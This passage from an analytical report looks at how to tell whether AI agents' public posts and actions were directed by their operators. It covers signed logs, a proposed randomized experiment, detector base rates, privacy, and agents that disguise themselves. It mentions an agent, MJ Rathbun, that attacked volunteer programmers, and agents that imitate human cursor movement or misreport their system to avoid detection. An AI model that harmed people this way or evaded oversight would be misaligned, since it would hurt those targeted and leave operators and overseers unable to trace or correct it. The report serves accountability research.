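| Signed request | No | No | No, although a card may declare a general purpose |
| Signed log | Yes, if it includes the model's output | Yes, if the entry was true when the software wrote it | Often, if it includes everything the model read |
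| Investigator access | Yes, if the records are complete | Usually | Often, but training may also have shaped the goal |

### The missing experiment

Most agents that have already acted in public left no such log, so outsiders will still have to judge from text and timing. None of the attempts to sort Moltbook's posts tested its method on posts whose origin was known for certain. An experiment could fix that at moderate cost:

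1. Researchers recruit 100 operators, whose agents use a variety of models and personality files, and let the agents post for a month.
2. A computer picks random times during each operator's waking hours. At half of these times the operator gives an instruction, such as a topic or an exact text, and at the other half they do nothing. A log records every instruction and approval.
3. Analysts receive only what the public can see. For each post, they estimate the probability that a person directed it.
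4. The researchers open the log only after the analysts have submitted their estimates, then count the errors.

The times need to be random because operators who chose their own times might step in mainly in the evening, or when their agent was already getting attention. A method could then score well by detecting evenings or popular threads. The times when operators do nothing provide a fair comparison, since they involve the same agents at similar hours. The analysts must not see the log, so that they can't adjust their methods to fit it.

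With 400 directed posts and 400 undirected ones, a measured accuracy of 90% on either kind would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The true margin would be wider because posts by the same agent resemble each other. Adding agents would therefore narrow it more than collecting more posts from each agent.

Researchers should also run a second round in which operators try to hide their instructions, because a method that works on careless operators may fail on someone with a reason to deceive. For attacks like MJ Rathbun's, the targets would have to be volunteers or staged accounts. The results would need updating as new models come out.

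The Columbia University researchers who ran their own agents on Moltbook knew when they had restarted the agents by hand. That information is part of what is needed to test whether outsiders can spot human direction, but the researchers did not run such a test.

### Why 90% accuracy isn't enough

Suppose that the experiment finds a detector that is right 90% of the time on directed posts and 90% of the time on undirected ones. Someone then uses it on 1,000 posts, of which 5% are directed:

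| | Flagged as directed | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not directed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged posts (32%) are directed, so anyone who accused all 140 operators would be wrong about 95 of them. The detector flags a small share of undirected posts, but there are so many of these posts that false alarms outnumber correct ones.

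If half of the posts were directed, 90% of the flags would be correct. So the same detector could be quite useful on viral screenshots, where staged posts are probably common, and nearly useless on ordinary ones. If only 5% of posts were directed, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of undirected posts if 90% of its flags were to be correct.

Known error rates would still make a weak detector useful for estimating the overall share of directed posts:

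true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this is (14% − 10%) ÷ (90% − 10%), which gives the correct 5%. Someone who didn't know the error rates might report 14%, nearly three times the correct figure. Nobody can correct Li's estimate from posting times in this way, because nobody has measured how often that method is wrong.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

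A complete log of a personal agent could include its owner's emails, medical questions and passwords. Hashes reduce this privacy risk because the independent service never needs the text itself. If the text is short and predictable, someone could still guess it by hashing likely candidates and comparing the results, but the software can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it. Investigators still need the full log, so it must be stored somewhere, and a thief could take it.

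Registration creates a similar risk. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to doxxing (having their private details published), discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. Keeping names with an intermediary helps, but a database of everyone who runs an agent would be an attractive target, and Moltbook protected its users' secrets badly.

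Privacy also conflicts with accountability in the design of signatures. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person, because others could use it to track that person. They prefer keys that represent a role or a company. This is sensible for privacy, but a valid signature might then lead only to a software company with thousands of customers.

One compromise is to require more from agents that can do more damage. *IDs for AI Systems* considers identifiers most justified when a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people. Goli argues that an agent summarising public documents needs less monitoring than one that can move money or send messages. Such a rule would leave many harmless agents alone but still cover MJ Rathbun, because it dealt with volunteer programmers.

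### Agents that don't cooperate

OpenClaw is free software, so a user can remove any part of the program that signs requests or keeps a log. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it could be ineffective to certify companies if many users modify and run their own agents.

To refuse agents that don't sign their requests, websites would first have to recognise them as agents. Meunier and Major point out that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is automated, human or hiding anything. People using ordinary browsers don't sign their requests either, so a site that accepted only signed requests would shut out most of its human visitors.

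Agents are also getting harder to recognise. According to Arkose Labs' *Your customers brought an agent*, Meta's personal agent Muse imitates a human hand moving a cursor, and in October it began arriving through home and mobile internet connections. Another agent, Instinct, reports its operating system as Windows when it runs on Linux. Arkose has a commercial interest in making detection look difficult, but the *AI Agent Index* had also found agents that resembled ordinary browser traffic.

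People may disguise these agents for harmless reasons. Arkose Labs reports that many of its customers start by blocking all agents, so an agent that identifies itself may be unable to buy what its owner wants. Chan and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate channel with simpler pages and higher usage limits, which would give people a reason to identify their agents. That might persuade the makers of shopping agents, but it would do little to persuade an operator who wants to order an attack and blame the software.

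Signed logs could still help operators who did nothing of the kind. If MJ Rathbun's operator was telling the truth, a log held by the model company could have supported their denial much better than an anonymous blog post. As more operators keep such logs, not having one may start to look suspicious, although some people will always have good reasons to keep their agents' records private.
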